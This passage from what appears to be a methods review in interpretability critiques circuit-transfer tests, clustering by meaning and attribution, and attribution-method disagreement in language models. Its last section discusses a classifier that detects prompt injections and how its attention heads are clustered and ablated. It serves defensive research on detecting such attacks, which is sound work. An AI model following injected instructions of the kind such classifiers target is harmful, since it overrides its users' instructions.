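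Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran interchange interventions on the full models, swapping the last token's activations between prompts from different bands. The four larger models gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands, and the success rates for swaps between bands were within 0.4 points of those for swaps within a band.

These swaps are weaker support than they appear to be, because the results come from the layer where swaps worked best, which was layer 21 of 24 in the largest model and layer 23 of 24 in the 410M model. By then the activations may already hold the finished answer, so a swap would transfer it regardless of how the model found it. In Pîslar and colleagues' experiment, the full sum passed the test in every layer for a similar reason. The swaps show that the model stores its answer in the same form for rare and common words. Swapping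 the output of an earlier step, such as the record of the preceding word, would be a stricter test of how the model finds that answer.

### Coarse evaluation

How a circuit is evaluated can hide how incomplete it is. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the edges that ACDC had selected. Source-level evaluation, a common alternative, keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. If a head sends information to 50 later components and the circuit includes one of those connections, source-level evaluation also keeps the other 49.

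In the largest model, the universal core scored 12% with only its own edges and about 97% at source level, which includes many extra edges. The gap was 85 percentage points, compared with 22 in the smallest model. Because of the extra edges, two different circuits can score well on the same inputs even if the selected edges of one would fail on their own. Successful transfer at source level is therefore poor evidence that two circuits share a mechanism.

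### A task with two known rules

The failure to find separate mechanisms is convincing only if the same procedure can find them when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of the prompt indicates which one applies. Under one cue, the model must copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, and under the other it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it memorised in training.

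Seven models learned both rules, and ablations confirmed that in six of them the rules relied on different parts of the network. Removing the attention heads from the last three of the four layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers. Removing the MLP blocks, the parts of a layer that process each position separately, did the opposite.

The researchers then ran the usual extraction and transfer tests on these six models. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and a circuit scored only 58% on the other rule. The scoring compares two answers, one from each rule, so guessing would score 50%.

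The procedure can evidently detect two mechanisms that use different kinds of components. This is an easy case, though, and the researchers had excluded the model whose rules did not separate cleanly. Two mechanisms in a pretrained model may share many components, and the control does not show that the procedure would tell them apart.

A smaller replication used subject–verb agreement, in which the model chooses "is" or "are" and the subject's frequency varies. Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%, and the edges shared by most conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. The circuits for rare words were not consistently larger this time, and the one-way pattern reversed in four of the five models. This supports the view that the pattern in the copying task came from circuit size.

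### What these tests could miss

In their transfer test, Bayat Makou and colleagues found an own-band advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points in every model. They estimate that the test has an 80% chance of detecting an advantage as small as 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. They attribute the advantage they found to replacing ablated activations with values from corrupted prompts, because it disappeared when they set those activations to zero instead. But zeroing reduced the three largest models' accuracy to near chance, which left too little accuracy to compare, so a little real specialization remains possible.

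Their circuits also keep or remove each edge at all token positions at once. If the model used an edge at one position for rare words and at a different position for common words, the circuits would look identical and transfer perfectly.

They also do not separate the features that a component carries, so they would miss a difference like the one between the signals that reach GPT-2's copying head in the two prompt families. The copying experiment is therefore good evidence against separate routes through the model, but not against differences in the signals carried along a route.

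The models do process rare words differently in one respect, because their predictions for these words settle later. When the researchers read off a provisional answer after each layer, it settled 78% to 90% of the way through the network for rare words and 61% to 72% of the way for common ones. The cause of the delay is unclear, but it also appears in the extracted circuits, so one set of edges can support processing that varies with the input.

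### Circuit families without a transfer test

If nobody has tested two families of circuits for transfer, their separation shows only that the extraction method gives different results for two kinds of prompt. A statistically reliable difference does not show more than this, because the difference between frequency bands was reliable too.

This applies to the prompt families that Franco and colleagues found in Pythia. Their method can detect differences between signals that a comparison of edges would miss, but it too uses a threshold, so small differences can change what a circuit includes. A suitable transfer test would keep only the signals in one family's circuit, run the model on the other family's prompts, and then repeat this with the families swapped.

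Researchers should also extract several circuits from each group. If two circuits from one group differ as much as circuits from different groups, there is no structural difference to explain. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions, keeping only edges that appear in most of them, and at least five extractions for models with a billion or more parameters.

### Answers with the same meaning

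Clustering texts by meaning can produce the opposite error, because a model may reach similar answers in different ways. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, tried to prevent this by clustering answers on meaning and attribution together.

They gave the language model Qwen3-8B 300 ambiguous questions and sampled 500 different answers to each. An embedding model turned each answer into a vector for its meaning. For the attribution vector, they used transcoders, networks trained to imitate the model's MLP blocks with a small number of active features. The attribution of feature $j$ is its activation $h_j$ times the gradient of the answer's score, averaged over the answer's $T$ tokens:

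$$a_j=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_j\,\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_j}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the model's raw score for token $t$, minus the average score over the vocabulary. The clustering then minimises

$$H+\beta\big[\gamma D_{\text{meaning}}+(1-\gamma)D_{\text{attribution}}\big]$$

The two $D$ terms measure how far answers lie from their cluster's centre. The entropy $H$ penalises using more clusters, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between meaning and attribution. Splitting a single cluster into equal halves raises $H$ by 0.69 (with natural logarithms), so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the rest of the formula by more than that. A larger $\beta$ therefore gives more clusters.

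Clusters based on meaning differed from those based on attribution. At one setting ($\beta=1$, $\gamma=0.5$), the average attribution distance within clusters was 42.1 for k-means on meaning and 29.5 for k-means on attribution. The average distances in meaning were 0.13 and 0.18, respectively. The joint method had an attribution distance of 9.2, but it uses centres that minimise that distance, unlike k-means.

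To test the clusters, Cho and colleagues took one representative answer from each and selected the five or ten features with the largest attributions. To steer the model towards a cluster, they strengthened the features that favoured the answer and weakened those that opposed it. To steer away, they did the reverse. If the features matter for the whole cluster, steering towards it should raise the scores of its answers and steering away should lower them. The table shows the average changes at the same setting. At full strength, steering doubles some features and removes others.

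| Source of the features | Away, full strength | Away, half strength | Towards, half strength | Towards, full strength | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative of a joint cluster | −1.80 | −0.63 | +0.49 | +0.63 | 0.33 |
| Random answer from a joint cluster | −1.13 | −0.45 | +0.18 | +0.20 | 0.15 |
| Representative of a meaning-only cluster | −0.38 | +0.06 | −0.05 | −0.51 | −0.02 |

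Across nine settings, the correlation between steering strength and effect was 0.20 to 0.39 for joint clusters and −0.13 to 0.05 for meaning-only clusters. In the last row, the features had an effect even though the correlation was near zero, because strong steering in either direction lowered the scores and the two effects cancelled out. A likely reason is that the features suit the representative's own wording. Strengthening them draws the model away from other ways of giving the same answer, and removing them disrupts processing that all the answers need. Cho and colleagues conclude that similar meaning does not reliably identify the features that matter for a cluster.

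Like Henn and colleagues' gradient clusters, the joint clusters have an advantage built into the test, because answers with similar attributions should respond alike when someone changes a feature. The steering results confirm that the attributions predict real effects, but they are weaker evidence that each cluster has its own mechanism. Cho and colleagues also did not steer with clusters based on attribution alone, so their results don't show how much the meaning vectors contributed. And they measured each direction's effect only on its own cluster. If one cluster's features raised the scores of every other cluster just as much, this would be another case of phantom specialization.

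Even joint clusters can merge mechanisms. When the model answered a question about who sang a song, the three coarsest clusters differed mainly in style. Answers in the first two named a solo artist, with the song title in bold in only one of them, and answers in the third described a band. The names varied widely within each cluster. Because the attribution is an average over the whole answer, the few tokens in the name have little weight, and the clusters may reveal little about how the model chose the name.

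### Two attribution methods, two circuits

Clusters can also depend on the attribution method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared EAP-IG, which Rai and colleagues used, with RelP, which replaces the gradient with a signal based on layer-wise relevance propagation. They applied both methods to five models on six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science questions. They defined a task's circuit as the components that scored in the top 10% for at least half of the task's 1,000 examples.

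The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. For circuits of equal size, that means about 37% and 72% of the components are shared, respectively. Clustering all these circuits together would probably separate them by attribution method before separating them by task.

Much of this disagreement comes from which components each method tends to select. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up more than 90% of the average EAP-IG circuit, and many of these blocks contribute to every task. Very different circuits worked equally well in the copying experiment, so the disagreement does not show that one method is wrong.

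Li and Subramani's result also does not prove that the two methods would group inputs differently, because clustering depends only on which inputs have similar scores. Two methods could highlight different components and still group the same prompts together. Li and Subramani did not cluster inputs, but their result is a reason to check. A researcher can cluster the same prompts with each method's scores and count how often the two clusterings agree on whether a pair of prompts belongs together. Agreement would make a division more credible, as it did for name order in GPT-2.

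The choice of units matters too. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with individual neurons from the MLP blocks. With EAP-IG, they found:

| Units | Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

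Whole components recur across examples but hardly distinguish one task from another, so clustering by them risks merging different mechanisms. Neurons distinguish tasks well, but few recur across examples of the same task, so clustering by neurons risks splitting one mechanism into many groups. In one model, sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons, so using a more interpretable unit did not solve the problem.

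### Three clusters of harmless prompts

Both errors are possible in a study of a classifier that detects prompt injections, texts meant to make a language model ignore its instructions. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) gave each prompt an influence score, which adds up the contributions of all the classifier's attention heads:

$$S=\sum_{k,h}\Delta_{k,h}\,C_{k,h}\,\alpha_k$$

For head $h$ in layer $k$, $\Delta_{k,h}$ is how far the head pushes the answer towards "injection", and a negative value means it pushes towards "benign". $C_{k,h}$ is the head's share of its layer's output, and $\alpha_k$ is the layer's share of the total.

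Among benign prompts that the classifier got right, the scores had three peaks. Bouger and colleagues divided these prompts into three clusters by running k-means on the score:

| Cluster | Prompts | Median length | Over 1,000 characters | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | 2,112 | 2,103 characters | 74.6% | Long, structured prompts, often questions and answers |
| C1 | 11,377 | 313 characters | 8.9% | General instructions |
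| C2 | 6,942 | 115 characters | 14.3% | Very short prompts and tasks such as translation |

The clusters suggest that the classifier reaches the answer "benign" through several internal regimes. But the texts in different clusters also differ greatly in length and format, and a single mechanism could produce different totals for long and short texts. Different mechanisms could also fall in the same cluster, because a total does not show which heads produced it. If two heads contribute +0.1 and −0.3 on one prompt, and two different heads contribute +0.3 and −0.5 on another, both prompts score −0.2 and fall in the same cluster.

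Bouger and colleagues did not test whether the three clusters use different mechanisms. They ablated the six most influential heads for correctly detected injections and for correctly classified benign prompts, but treated all the benign prompts as one group. Removing the heads with the highest influence scores for benign prompts reduced the number of correct answers by only nine out of about 20,000 on those prompts, and by 138 on injections. The ablations show that the heads have some effect on the classifier, but not that different heads matter in different clusters.

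A better test would identify the most influential heads in each cluster, then ablate each set on new prompts from all three clusters. It should measure the change in the classifier's raw score, since so few answers change, and include random sets of heads for comparison. If the clusters are separate regimes, each set should matter most in its own cluster. To control for length, the test could use only prompts over 1,000 characters and match them by format as far as possible. Every cluster has about a thousand or more prompts of that length. If each set still mattered most in its own cluster, length would not explain the difference. If all three sets mattered about equally in every cluster, the three peaks would more likely reflect one mechanism responding to different kinds of text.
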